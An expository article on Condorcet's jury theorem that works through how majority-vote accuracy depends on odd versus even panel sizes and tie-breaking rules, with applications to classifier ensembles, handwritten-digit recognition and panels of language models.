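# Odd and even numbers of voters: how majority-vote accuracy changes with the size of the group

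## Majority voting and Condorcet's theorem

In majority voting, a group adopts the answer that more than half of its members give. Condorcet's jury theorem, a result in probability theory, describes how often such a group is right and how its accuracy changes as the group grows. Under the theorem's conditions, a larger group is more accurate than a smaller one when both have an odd number of members, and a very large group is almost never wrong.

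The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the theorem in 1785 in a long essay on the probability of majority decisions. His purpose was political. Barnett's *The French Connection* places the essay within a wider inquiry into how members of a society could be sufficiently sure that juries, legislatures and electorates decide correctly. Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, drawing on the historian Keith Baker, links the essay to authority through the argument that a person has reason to accept the state's decisions only if the community's judgment is more likely to be right than that person's own. The theorem provides the figure for the community's reliability that this argument needs. Mossel's *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) notes that Condorcet also used the theorem to argue for wider participation in decisions.

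The same mathematics applies outside politics. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) uses it to motivate ensembles, sets of classifiers (programs that sort inputs into classes) whose outputs are combined into one answer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies it to people who put one question to several AI models, or to the same model several times.

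A voter can be a person, a classifier, or one call to a language model. A panel is a group of n voters whose answers go into a decision. A voter's skill, p, is the probability that the voter answers correctly, and P(n) is the probability that a panel of n voters decides correctly. A strict majority is more than half of all votes. Votes are independent if knowing that one voter is right gives no information about whether another is right.

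### A panel of voters with skill 0.7

Suppose three doctors look at a scan and each says whether it shows a tumour. Each is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, where the factor of 3 is there because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability P(3) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. The panel does better than any of its members because the majority is still right when only one doctor is wrong.

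The calculation for larger panels has the same form. Write an odd panel size as 2m+1, so that m+1 votes make a strict majority. The panel is right when at least m+1 of its members are right, and the binomial formula adds up the ways in which this can happen:

P(2m+1) = Σ C(2m+1, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(2m+1−k), summed over k from m+1 to 2m+1

C(2m+1, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. For five voters of skill 0.7, the sum has three terms: 0.309 for exactly three right, 0.360 for exactly four and 0.168 for all five. They add up to 0.837.

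### The theorem and its proof

Condorcet's theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number n of voters decide by strict majority, and each voter independently has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer. If p is above one half and below 1, the probability P(n) that the majority is correct rises with each pair of voters added and tends to 1 as n grows.

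Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, also state the other two cases. If p is below one half, P(n) falls with each added pair of voters and tends to 0. If p is exactly one half, P(n) stays at one half whatever the size of the panel. Majority voting therefore amplifies a tendency to be wrong as well as a tendency to be right. When p is 0.3, the probability of a correct decision is 0.300 for a single voter, 0.216 for a panel of three and 0.099 for a panel of nine.

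The theorem's restriction to odd group sizes is easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) puts "odd" in brackets before "group size", and a recent version of the theorem in *Bridging Dependence* (2026) also covers only "odd-numbered, homogeneous groups of independent and reliable agents". The proof shows why the theorem increases the group size by two voters at a time.

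Adding two voters to a panel of 2m+1 can change the majority decision only if the panel has split by a single vote. If one answer leads by three votes or more, it still leads by at least one after two opposing votes. A single-vote lead can be for either the correct answer or the wrong one.

- The panel is right by one vote, with m+1 voters right and m wrong. The probability of this is C(2m+1, m+1) · p^(m+1) · (1 − p)^m. The decision goes from right to wrong only if both newcomers are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^2.
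- The panel is wrong by one vote, with m voters right and m+1 wrong. The probability of this is C(2m+1, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^(m+1), and C(2m+1, m) is the same number as C(2m+1, m+1). The decision goes from wrong to right only if both newcomers are right, which has probability p^2.

Multiply out each case and the two products share the factor C(2m+1, m+1) · (p(1 − p))^(m+1). The rescue of a wrong panel carries one further factor p, and the spoiling of a right panel carries one further factor 1 − p. The difference between those two is 2p − 1, so the net gain is

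P(2m+3) − P(2m+1) = C(2m+1, m+1) · (p(1 − p))^(m+1) · (2p − 1)

Every factor except the last, 2p − 1, is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so the gain is positive when p is above one half, negative when it is below and zero when it is exactly one half. Shteingart and colleagues gave the full argument because they found no compact proof in the textbooks, although Grofman and colleagues had already published an equivalent formula without its derivation.

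When a panel of three voters with skill 0.7 grows to five, the two new voters can overturn a correct majority or correct a wrong one. The original panel is right by one vote with probability 0.441, and both new voters are wrong with probability 0.09, so they overturn a correct majority with probability 0.040. The original panel is wrong by one vote with probability 0.189, and both new voters are right with probability 0.49, so they correct a wrong majority with probability 0.093. Although one-vote majorities are more often right than wrong, accuracy rises by 0.053 because the new voters are much more likely to be both right than both wrong.

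### Accuracy from one voter to nine

The gain from adding two voters shrinks as the panel grows, in proportion to the probability that the panel splits by one vote. For a panel of 2m+1 voters, the probability of a one-vote split in either direction is C(2m+1, m+1) · (p(1 − p))^m. The gain is this probability times p(1 − p)(2p − 1), a factor that is fixed for a given skill p. At p = 0.7, the factor is 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084.

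| Voters, n | P(n) at skill 0.7 | Probability of a one-vote split | Gain from two more voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.630 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.441 | 0.037 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.324 | 0.027 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.245 | 0.021 |

A single vote decides the result less often in larger panels, so adding two voters is less likely to change it. Going from one voter to three removes more than a quarter of the errors. Going from seven to nine raises accuracy by less than three percentage points.

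P(n) is the accuracy of a panel before the votes are counted. After the count, if the two answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the probability that the majority is right depends on the margin and not on the size of the panel. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p), which is 7/3 at skill 0.7, and each vote against it divides the odds by the same amount, so opposing votes cancel. A panel of nine that splits 5–4 is right with probability 0.7, the same as a single voter, while one that splits 7–2 is right with probability 0.986. The figure of 0.901 for P(9) is an average over all possible splits. Shteingart and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that no other way of combining the votes beats majority rule under these assumptions, because the side with more votes always has the better odds.

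### Very large panels

The proof that P(n) rises does not show that it approaches 1, since a quantity can increase forever and still level off below 1. The usual argument for the limit uses the law of large numbers. As the panel grows, the share of its members who are right settles closer to p. If p is above one half, the share almost certainly ends up above one half too, and then the majority is right. Enlarging the panel does not make its members agree. At skill 0.7, about three voters in ten remain wrong however large the panel is, and Sasahara and colleagues point out that someone who sees all the votes of a large panel will nearly always see disagreement.

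Shteingart and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how far a random quantity strays from its average, to show that a panel of n members with skill p has a probability of error below 4p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)^2). At skill 0.7 this bound is 5.25/n, which guarantees an error below 1% once the panel has 525 members. The bound is very cautious, since the binomial formula gives an error below 1% from 31 voters on. Grofman and colleagues note that 13 voters suffice at skill 0.8.

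Another proof starts with a single voter's accuracy, p, and adds the gain from each later pair of voters. The infinite series of gains sums to exactly 1 − p, so the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows. When p is 0.7, the gains total 0.3, and the first four pairs account for 0.201 of that.

### Skill close to one half

These figures depend heavily on how far p is above one half. At p = 0.51, adding the first pair of voters raises accuracy from 0.510 to 0.515, and a panel of 101 voters still reaches only about 0.58. The early gains are small because the last factor in the gain formula, 2p − 1, is 0.02 instead of 0.4.

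The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* has the panel sizes at which accuracy first passes 0.8:

| Skill of each voter | Smallest odd panel with accuracy above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.600 | 17 |
| 0.550 | 71 |
| 0.510 | 1,771 |
| 0.505 | 7,083 |

Halving the distance between p and one half makes the panel needed for a given accuracy about four times as large. When p is near one half, the share of correct votes in a panel of n voters typically differs from p by about 1/(2√n), so halving that deviation takes four times as many voters. If p is 0.51, the margin over one half is 0.01. With 101 voters, the typical deviation is about 0.05, five times the margin, so the majority is often wrong by chance. With 9,999 voters, the deviation is about 0.005, half the margin, and the majority's accuracy is about 0.977.

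The main entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes convergence as fast even for slightly competent voters, which is fair for an electorate of millions. For a jury, a committee or a dozen calls to a language model, pooling votes of skill 0.51 adds little accuracy, and a small improvement in the voters' skill would help more than any practical increase in their number. Raising a lone voter's skill from 0.51 to 0.60 improves accuracy more than adding a hundred voters of skill 0.51. Condorcet seems to have agreed; according to Urken, he repeatedly called the competence of the voters more important than any other feature of a voting procedure.

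### Two separate conclusions

Condorcet's theorem concludes both that larger groups are more accurate and that very large groups are nearly infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call these conclusions growing reliability and infallibility. Growing reliability is harder to prove. Mossel also counts it as the new part of the theorem, because mathematicians of Condorcet's day already knew the law of large numbers, from which infallibility follows directly.

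Condorcet's theorem claims that larger odd-sized panels are more accurate and that their accuracy approaches 1 as they grow. Either claim can hold without the other. If voters differ in skill but all stay above some fixed level higher than one half, a large enough panel is almost certain to be right, yet adding a weak voter can make a small panel less accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe panels whose members face helpful evidence on most questions but misleading evidence on some. The accuracy of these panels can keep rising with odd panel size but level off below 1.

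They conclude that infallibility is false in almost all real applications and that growing reliability is the claim worth defending. Their example is a court case in which an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security recording. Each juror who watches the recording is likely to go wrong, and a hundred more jurors would watch the same recording. This objection is strong, and the theorem can't be used to rebut it because it assumes that no such shared source of error exists.

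The claim that majorities become infallible as the group grows has little practical bearing on small panels. Someone choosing between three voters and five, or between five and six, needs to know how the extra voters will change the panel's accuracy. Whether the panel is odd or even matters to that choice, but it hardly affects accuracy in the limit because exact ties become very rare in very large panels.

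### The conditions

Each condition of the theorem does a particular job in the proof.

- The panel is odd. An odd panel can never tie, so there is always a decision for the two newcomers to leave alone or overturn. An even panel can split down the middle, and its accuracy then depends on what happens to ties.
- The question has two answers. Every wrong vote then supports the same rival. With ten possible answers the wrong votes may scatter, and the correct answer can come first with less than half of the votes.
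- The panel decides by strict majority. If a decision needs two thirds of the votes, the panels on which extra voters can have an effect are no longer the ones that split by a single vote.
- All voters have the same skill. The proof uses one p for the newcomers and for the existing members. Newcomers with less skill spoil right decisions more often and rescue wrong ones less often.
- The votes are independent. The proof multiplies probabilities, and it takes for granted that the newcomers are as likely to be right when the panel is in error as when it is correct. A secret ballot does not secure this. Voters who never meet can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence, and so can classifiers that share a common base.
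- Skill is above one half. Otherwise the last factor of the gain formula is zero or negative.
- The same p holds for every question. A voter who is right on 70% of a set of questions may have a skill of 0.9 on most of them and 0.3 on the rest, and a larger panel does worse on the questions where skill is 0.3.

Grofman and colleagues list a further assumption, that the two answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand. The proof that accuracy rises doesn't need this assumption if each voter is equally skilled whichever answer is correct. The assumption matters for the claim that majority rule is the best rule, because if one answer was far more probable from the start, a narrow majority for the other may not outweigh that.

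The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists independently of the vote and that p stays fixed as the panel grows. The second assumption does not always hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that members of large bodies may feel less responsible for the outcome and put less effort into their judgment, and that some bodies are too large for useful discussion. If each voter's skill falls as the panel grows, there can be a best size, beyond which adding members makes the majority less accurate even when all of them are equally skilled.

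Condorcet knew that he had begun with a simplified case. In the passage that Barnett translates, he assumes that voters have "equal insight", do not influence one another and vote in good faith. Part IV of the essay considers voters who differ in skill, sway each other's votes or act in bad faith, as well as voters whose chance of being right changes from one decision to the next. He considered this work necessary before anyone could apply the theory in practice.

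## From three voters to four: what happens at a tie

Suppose a fourth doctor, also with skill 0.7 and independent of the others, joins the three looking at the scan. Three doctors can't tie but four can, and although one extra vote can create a tie, it can't directly reverse a decision. If the first three agree, they stay at least two votes ahead however the fourth votes. If they split 2–1, the fourth vote makes the score either 3–1 or 2–2.

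Four doctors can arrive at a tie by two routes.

- The first three are right by 2–1, which has probability 0.441, and the newcomer is wrong, which has probability 0.3. The product is 0.1323.
- The first three are wrong by 2–1, which has probability 0.189, and the newcomer is right, which has probability 0.7. The product is again 0.1323.

Together these add up to 0.2646, so about one scan in four ends in a tie. In half of these cases the fourth voter has turned a correct majority into a tie, and in the other half a wrong one. The effect on accuracy depends entirely on the rule for handling ties.

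Adding a competent fourth doctor can lower the panel's accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how ties are treated. If a tie counts as a failure, the panel loses the correct decisions that the newcomer turned into ties, and its accuracy drops from 0.784 to 0.784 − 0.1323 = 0.652. If a tie counts as a success, the panel gains the wrong decisions that the newcomer turned into ties, and its accuracy rises to 0.784 + 0.1323 = 0.916. If the panel tosses a fair coin, it loses half of those correct decisions and gains half of the wrong ones, so its accuracy stays at 0.784.

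### Choosing a tie rule

Each of these figures is the answer to a reasonable question, and Condorcet himself separated the questions. In the preliminary discourse to his essay, he begins with an odd number of voters. He remarks that three probabilities are then equal, because an odd panel always reaches a decision: the probability that the panel decides correctly, that it avoids a wrong decision, and that a decision it has given is correct. He later considers even panels, for which he requires a lead of some fixed even number of votes before a decision is valid.

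A panel of four doctors, each with skill 0.7, decides correctly with probability 0.652 and avoids a wrong decision with probability 0.916. It reaches a decision with probability 0.735, and those decisions are right with probability 0.652/0.735 = 0.886. Three doctors always reach a decision, and it is right with probability 0.784. Adding the fourth doctor therefore makes decisions rarer but more reliable, which is better if a specialist can look at the tied scans and worse if nobody can.

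Many bodies instead give a tie to one particular answer. For example, a tied motion fails. A formula can also imply such a rule. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) defines majority voting between two classes, 0 and 1, as outputting 1 when the average vote is above one half, so a tie, where the average is exactly one half, produces a 0.

If the four doctors treat a tie as "no tumour", they are right with probability 0.916 on healthy scans and 0.652 on scans that show a tumour. When half the scans show a tumour, their overall accuracy is 0.784, the same as when they break ties with a coin toss. However, they miss 34.8% of tumours, compared with 21.6% with the coin toss, and raise fewer false alarms.

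### A fair coin makes the even voter worthless

The calculation for three and four voters also works for any odd panel of 2m+1 independent voters, each of skill p, when we add another such voter.

The probabilities of a one-vote lead are the ones in the proof of Condorcet's theorem. A lead for the correct answer becomes a tie if the newcomer is wrong, which contributes a further factor 1 − p, and a lead for the wrong answer becomes a tie if the newcomer is right, which contributes a further factor p. Both products come to

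t = C(2m+1, m+1) · (p(1 − p))^(m+1)

A one-vote lead for the correct answer is more common than a one-vote lead for the wrong answer, but a newcomer is less likely to vote against the correct answer, so the two kinds of lead produce ties equally often. The accuracy of the panel of 2m+2 voters is P(2m+1) − t if ties count as failures, P(2m+1) + t if they count as successes, and P(2m+1) if a coin toss settles them. The coin-toss result holds for every p, including values below one half.

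| Voters, n | Probability of a tie at skill 0.7 | Accuracy if a tie fails | Accuracy with a coin | Accuracy if a tie succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.420 | 0.490 | 0.700 | 0.910 |
| 4 | 0.265 | 0.652 | 0.784 | 0.916 |
| 6 | 0.185 | 0.744 | 0.837 | 0.930 |
| 8 | 0.136 | 0.806 | 0.874 | 0.942 |
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.850 | 0.901 | 0.953 |

When a coin toss settles ties, two voters are as accurate as one, four as accurate as three, and six as accurate as five. For skilled voters, accuracy therefore never falls as the group grows, but it rises only when the group reaches the next odd number. If each vote costs money, an odd number of voters is the better choice.

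The same identity can be proved without algebra. Suppose we dismiss one member of an even panel at random before the count. An answer with a majority in the full panel leads by at least two votes, so it still leads after the dismissal. If the full panel is tied, the dismissal leaves one answer ahead by one vote, and each answer is equally likely to lose a supporter, so the dismissal breaks the tie just as a coin toss would. An even panel that breaks ties with a coin toss is therefore as accurate as the average of the odd panels formed by dropping each member in turn. This proof also covers voters with unequal skill and votes that are not independent.

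### A newcomer with a different skill

Now let the newcomer have skill x while the 2m+1 existing voters keep skill p. With a coin, a tie is worth half a correct decision. The newcomer gains half a decision by being right when the panel is wrong by one vote, and loses half by being wrong when the panel is right by one vote. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives

change in accuracy = ½ · C(2m+1, m+1) · (p(1 − p))^m · (x − p)

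The factor between ½ and (x − p) is the probability that the original panel splits by one vote. The change in accuracy has the same sign as x − p, so the newcomer raises accuracy if x is greater than p and lowers it if x is smaller. A newcomer who is right more often than not can still lower accuracy. For example, adding a newcomer of skill 0.6 to three voters of skill 0.7 lowers their accuracy from 0.784 to 0.7525, because the newcomer's wrong votes turn correct decisions into ties more often than the right votes turn incorrect decisions into ties. A newcomer of skill 0.9 raises the accuracy to 0.847. Even an infallible newcomer raises it only to about 0.88, because three wrong colleagues outvote the newcomer and two wrong colleagues force a coin toss.

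The panel with one voter of skill 0.9 and three of skill 0.7 also shows how the averaging result works when skills differ. Removing the strongest voter leaves an accuracy of 0.784, while removing any of the others leaves 0.868. The average over the four possible removals is (0.784 + 3 × 0.868)/4 = 0.847, the same as the accuracy of all four voters with a coin flip to break ties. Removing a voter at random therefore loses no accuracy on average, but someone who knows which voter is strongest can remove a weaker one and get 0.868.

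That person can do better still by keeping all four and giving the strong voter a casting vote. The panel then gets a tie right whenever the strong voter is right, and its accuracy is 0.910. Cornelio, Donini and colleagues (2019), in *Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)*, describe an ensemble with a similar rule, in which a tie goes to the class preferred by the classifier that was most accurate on validation data (labelled examples kept apart for checking). They say elsewhere in the paper that they broke ties arbitrarily in their experiments, in alphabetical order. A casting vote helps only when the voters differ in skill. If they are equally skilled, the member with the casting vote is as likely to be wrong as right in a tie, so a coin toss would be just as accurate.

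Voters can also be better at recognising one answer than the other. Suppose each of three doctors spots a tumour with probability 0.6 and clears a healthy scan with probability 0.9, and the two kinds of scan are equally common. If a coin toss breaks ties, adding a fourth doctor with the same skills still leaves the panel's accuracy unchanged, because the identity holds for each kind of scan separately. A fourth doctor who is right with probability 0.7 on both kinds makes the panel more accurate, despite having a lower average skill than the others (0.70 against 0.75).

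This happens because the three doctors split 2–1 on 72% of tumour scans but only 27% of healthy ones, and the newcomer can change the result only where they split. On tumour scans, the newcomer is 0.1 more accurate than the others, which raises the group's accuracy by ½ × 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.036. On healthy scans, the newcomer is 0.2 less accurate, which lowers it by ½ × 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.027. Overall accuracy rises by half the difference, or 0.0045. Adding the same newcomer to a single doctor would lower accuracy by 0.025, because a single doctor always has a one-vote lead, so the newcomer's weakness on healthy scans has its full effect. As panels of such doctors grow, a larger share of close splits occurs on tumour scans, so the newcomer's effect depends more on skill at finding tumours.

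### Strict majority from one voter to ten

A strict majority rule counts a tie as a failure, so P(n) for an even panel is the probability that more than half its members are right. Lam's *Theory and Application of Majority Vote* tabulates this probability for two to ten voters and summarises theorems from a 1997 paper by Lam and C. Y. Suen. The table below gives those values and adds the value for a single voter.

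| Voters, n | Skill 0.1 | Skill 0.2 | Skill 0.3 | Skill 0.7 | Skill 0.8 | Skill 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.2000 | 0.3000 | 0.7000 | 0.8000 | 0.9000 |
| 2 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.6400 | 0.8100 |
| 3 | 0.0280 | 0.1040 | 0.2160 | 0.7840 | 0.8960 | 0.9720 |
| 4 | 0.0037 | 0.0272 | 0.0837 | 0.6517 | 0.8192 | 0.9477 |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 0.0579 | 0.1631 | 0.8369 | 0.9421 | 0.9914 |
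| 6 | 0.0013 | 0.0170 | 0.0705 | 0.7443 | 0.9011 | 0.9842 |
| 7 | 0.0027 | 0.0333 | 0.1260 | 0.8740 | 0.9667 | 0.9973 |
| 8 | 0.0004 | 0.0104 | 0.0580 | 0.8059 | 0.9437 | 0.9950 |
| 9 | 0.0009 | 0.0196 | 0.0988 | 0.9012 | 0.9804 | 0.9991 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0064 | 0.0473 | 0.8497 | 0.9672 | 0.9984 |

In every column, adding one voter to an odd-sized panel lowers the probability of a correct decision, and adding one to an even-sized panel raises it. At skill 0.7, a strict-majority panel of four is less accurate than a single voter, and an even-sized panel needs at least six members to be more accurate.

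The number of votes needed for a majority explains the pattern. Two votes out of three make a strict majority, but a panel of four needs three votes, or 75% of its members. A panel of five also needs three, which is only 60%. Adding one voter to an odd panel raises the number of votes needed by one, so no newcomer, however skilled, can improve the panel's accuracy under strict majority. Even an infallible fourth doctor would leave the accuracy of the first three at 0.784, because the extra vote could at most turn a wrong decision into a tie.

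Lam points out that adding a vote to an odd panel can only turn decisions into ties, and adding one to an even panel can only break ties, whether or not the votes are independent. The probabilities of a correct and a wrong decision therefore both fall when a vote is added to an odd panel and rise when one is added to an even panel. At skill 0.7, the probability of a wrong decision is 0.216 for three voters, 0.084 for four and 0.163 for five. Lam and Suen came to the theory after seeing this pattern in programs that read handwritten digits.

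The same arithmetic affects how often legislatures and courts pass anything. *Odd or Even* (Dougherty and Edward, 2009) compares small assemblies whose sizes differ by one. It finds that an assembly with an odd number of members is more likely to pass a proposal under absolute majority rule than one with an adjacent even number, and data on the United States appellate courts from 1940 to 1984 support this. Odd assemblies are also more likely to attain a quorum, and the paper finds a similar effect for the probability of a true judgment. A higher passage rate does not by itself show greater accuracy, since an assembly that passes more proposals passes more bad ones too. But the results suggest that adding or removing a single seat, even without intending to, changes how hard it is to get a decision.

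Mattei and Garreau credit Condorcet with noticing that accuracy no longer improves steadily once even panels are allowed, and with attributing this to ties. However, they swap "odd" and "even" in the sentence that gives his explanation. They also show that if voters may abstain, so that odd panels can tie too, accuracy eventually rises with every added voter.

### When an even panel beats the odd panel three smaller

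At skill 0.9 the zigzag is mild enough for the panels to fall into a simple order. Four voters beat one, six beat three, eight beat five, and so on. Lam gives the full ordering as

P(2) < P(1) < P(4) < P(3) < P(6) < P(5) < P(8) < P(7) < …

and puts the skill from which it holds for panels of every size at 0.8090. An even panel is always less accurate than the odd panel one smaller, so the ordering turns on whether a panel of 2m+2 voters beats one of 2m−1.

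To get from the smaller panel to the larger, add a pair of voters and then one more. The pair keeps the panel odd and raises accuracy by C(2m−1, m) · (p(1 − p))^m · (2p − 1), which is the gain formula from Condorcet's theorem. The last voter makes the panel even and, since ties fail, lowers accuracy by C(2m+1, m+1) · (p(1 − p))^(m+1). Dividing both quantities by C(2m−1, m) · (p(1 − p))^m shows that the larger panel is better when

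2p − 1 > r · p(1 − p), where r = 2(2m+1)/(m+1) = 4 − 2/(m+1)

For four voters against one, m is 1 and r is 3. The condition becomes 3p² − p − 1 > 0, so p must exceed (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.768. At skill 0.7, the left side is −0.23, so four voters do clearly worse than one.

As the panels grow, r rises towards 4 without reaching it, so the condition gets harder to meet. With r equal to 4, it becomes 4p² − 2p − 1 > 0, whose solution is p > (1 + √5)/4 ≈ 0.8090. At or above this skill, the even panel is more accurate at every size. Just below it, the even panel is more accurate only when the panels are small. At skill 0.8, for example, every even panel up to 14 voters is more accurate than the odd panel three smaller, panels of 16 and 13 are equally accurate, and from 18 voters on the smaller panel is more accurate. The table stops at ten, so its column for 0.8 still follows the ordering.

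At very low skill the order is different. When p is below 0.1208, each even panel is more often right than the odd panel three larger:

… < P(8) < P(9) < P(6) < P(7) < P(4) < P(5) < P(2) < P(3)

When voters are this inaccurate, adding more of them lowers accuracy more than ties do. The smallest pair sets the limit, since two voters are more accurate than five only when 3(1 − p)(1 − 2p) > 2, which requires p to be below 0.1208, and larger pairs allow higher values of p. Between the two limits, no single ordering holds for all panel sizes.

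### Even panels of voters who are usually wrong

When skill is below one half, odd panels get steadily less accurate as they grow, by Condorcet's theorem, but even panels under strict majority can improve for a while before they decline.

Start with 2k voters, who need k+1 correct votes, and add two more, so that the panel needs k+2. The newcomers create a correct decision if the panel was tied and both are right. They destroy one if the panel had exactly k+1 correct votes and both are wrong, which produces a tie. The gain minus the loss is

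P(2k+2) − P(2k) = C(2k, k) · (p(1 − p))^k · p · (p − (1 − p) · k/(k+1))

The last bracket is positive when p is greater than k/(2k+1). This threshold is 1/3 for going from two voters to four, 2/5 from four to six, and 3/7 from six to eight, and it approaches one half from below. Voters with skill of one half or more are always above it, so panels with an even number of such voters keep improving as they grow.

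At skill 0.45, the panel passes the threshold as long as k is 4 or less, so adding two voters last improves accuracy when the panel grows from eight to ten. Accuracy rises from 0.203 with two voters to 0.241 with four, 0.255 with six, 0.260 with eight and 0.262 with ten. It falls to 0.261 with twelve and then declines towards zero. Odd panels of the same voters start at 0.450 and become less accurate as they grow. Even panels improve at first because ties become less frequent, and up to ten voters this gain is larger than the loss from the growing weight of wrong votes.

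If ties count as successes, the same curve appears upside down for voters of skill 0.55. Their even panels are right with probability 0.797 at two voters and 0.738 at ten, and accuracy rises after that. Although each voter is better than chance, adding voters makes the panel less accurate at first, because the probability of a tie falls faster than the probability of a correct majority rises.

### Formulas that count ties as correct

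People often compute majority accuracy by starting the binomial sum at n/2 rounded up. This is right for odd n. With five voters, for example, the sum starts at three. For even n, the sum starts at exactly half the votes, so with four voters it starts at two and counts every tie as a correct decision. Starting at n/2 rounded down, plus one, gives the strict majority for all n.

The difference is large for small panels. By the rounded-up formula, two voters of skill 0.7 have an accuracy of 0.910, higher than the 0.901 of nine voters, but 0.910 is only the probability that at least one of the two is right. *Theoretical Model* (Saito, 2011), an interactive demonstration of Condorcet's theorem, also counts evenly divided votes as correct decisions, but it states this assumption openly.

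The choice of tie rule can still matter in panels of a hundred if the voters are barely better than chance. At skill 0.7, a hundred voters almost never tie. At skill 0.51, they tie about 8% of the time, and the panel's accuracy is 0.54 if ties count as wrong, 0.58 if a coin flip decides them, and 0.62 if they count as correct. With the coin flip, the panel's advantage over a single voter is about 0.07, which is smaller than the 0.08 difference between counting ties as wrong and counting them as correct.

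## Seven programs reading handwritten digits

Lam and Suen came across the odd-even effect while trying to make computers read handwriting more accurately. Handwriting varies so much that a single program was rarely accurate enough for cheques or payment forms, where misreading an amount is expensive. Many research groups had written such programs, so researchers began to let several of them vote on each character. Mattei and Garreau credit Lam and Suen with studying the odd-even effect thoroughly in their 1997 paper.

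Lam describes an experiment with seven programs by different researchers. Each program read the same 2,711 handwritten digits from addresses on United States mail and gave every digit a value from 0 to 9. The programs read 93.88%, 93.99%, 95.17%, 95.76%, 96.20%, 96.38% and 97.05% of the digits correctly. The best program misread about 80 digits.

The programs then voted in every possible combination of two or more. There were 21 pairs, 35 panels of three, 35 of four, 21 of five, 7 of six and one of all seven, or 120 panels in all. If more than half the programs in a panel gave a digit the same value, the panel accepted that value. Otherwise it rejected the digit, leaving it for another method or a human reader. Each panel therefore read a digit correctly, misread it or rejected it.

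Lam plotted the correct rate of all 120 panels against their error rate. The even panels lie to the lower left of the odd ones because they read fewer digits correctly and make fewer errors. They also reject more digits. The best position is the upper left, with many correct readings and few errors, but neither group is better on both measures.

### Why the votes need not be independent

As with the four doctors, adding a vote to an odd panel can only remove decisions, and adding one to an even panel can only create them, whether or not the votes are independent. This still holds with ten possible answers, although a panel can then lack a majority without an exact tie. Suppose three programs read a digit as 3, 3 and 8, so the panel accepts 3. If a fourth program reads 5, then 3 has only half the votes, and the panel rejects the digit even though 3 has the most votes.

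This comparison is between a panel and the same panel with one more program. Four strong programs may still read more digits correctly than three weak ones, which is why Lam writes only that even panels "tend to" have lower rates. No panel of four can have a higher correct rate or error rate than any of the four panels of three inside it, and each panel of three is part of the same number of panels of four. The average correct and error rates for panels of four therefore cannot be higher than those for panels of three. The programs could affect only the size of the difference, so its direction was certain before the experiment.

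### Wrong votes must agree to win

An odd panel always reaches a decision when there are two possible answers, but a digit has ten possible values. Three programs can read the same digit as 3, 5 and 8, which leaves no majority, so odd panels also reject some digits. *Rejection Versus Error in a Multiple Experts Environment* (Lam and Suen, 1998) shows this in a larger experiment with nine programs that read digits from US mail. Lam and Suen started with the two weakest programs and added the others in order of increasing accuracy. In the table, reliability is the share of accepted readings that are correct.

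| Programs | Correct (%) | Errors (%) | Rejections (%) | Reliability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.52 | 2.55 | 5.94 | 97.29 |
| 3 | 94.65 | 3.69 | 1.66 | 96.25 |
| 4 | 93.77 | 2.03 | 4.21 | 97.88 |
| 5 | 95.39 | 2.43 | 2.18 | 97.51 |
| 6 | 94.91 | 1.51 | 3.58 | 98.43 |
| 7 | 96.02 | 2.03 | 1.95 | 97.93 |
| 8 | 95.72 | 1.40 | 2.88 | 98.56 |
| 9 | 96.46 | 1.59 | 1.95 | 98.38 |

Having ten possible answers helps because wrong votes win only if they agree. If three independent programs each have skill 0.95, at least two are right on 99.275% of digits, and the panel reads those correctly however many possible answers there are. At least two programs are wrong on the remaining 0.725%. If there were only two possible answers, the panel would misread all of these digits. With ten, and with mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong values, two wrong programs choose the same value only one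 time in nine. The panel then misreads 0.083% of all digits and rejects 0.642%.

The real programs agreed on wrong values far more often than in the calculation. In the calculation, about 11% of the panel's failures to read a digit correctly are errors and the rest are rejections. For the three weakest real programs, 69% were errors. A badly written 4 that looks like a 9 may well mislead several programs in the same way.

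The two weakest programs were not independent. They were both right on the same 91.52% of digits, so each failed on at most 8.48%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on at most 0.0848 × 0.0848 = 0.72% of digits, but they agreed on a wrong value for 2.55%.

Language models also share wrong answers, and choosing models that share fewer of them makes a panel more accurate. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how much the text of one helps to compress the text of another. They then formed panels of five from models whose text had little structure in common. Across ten benchmarks, these panels did modestly better under majority vote than other panels whose members were equally accurate. They gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and 72.4 correct answers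 instead of 71.6. The remaining questions went unanswered.

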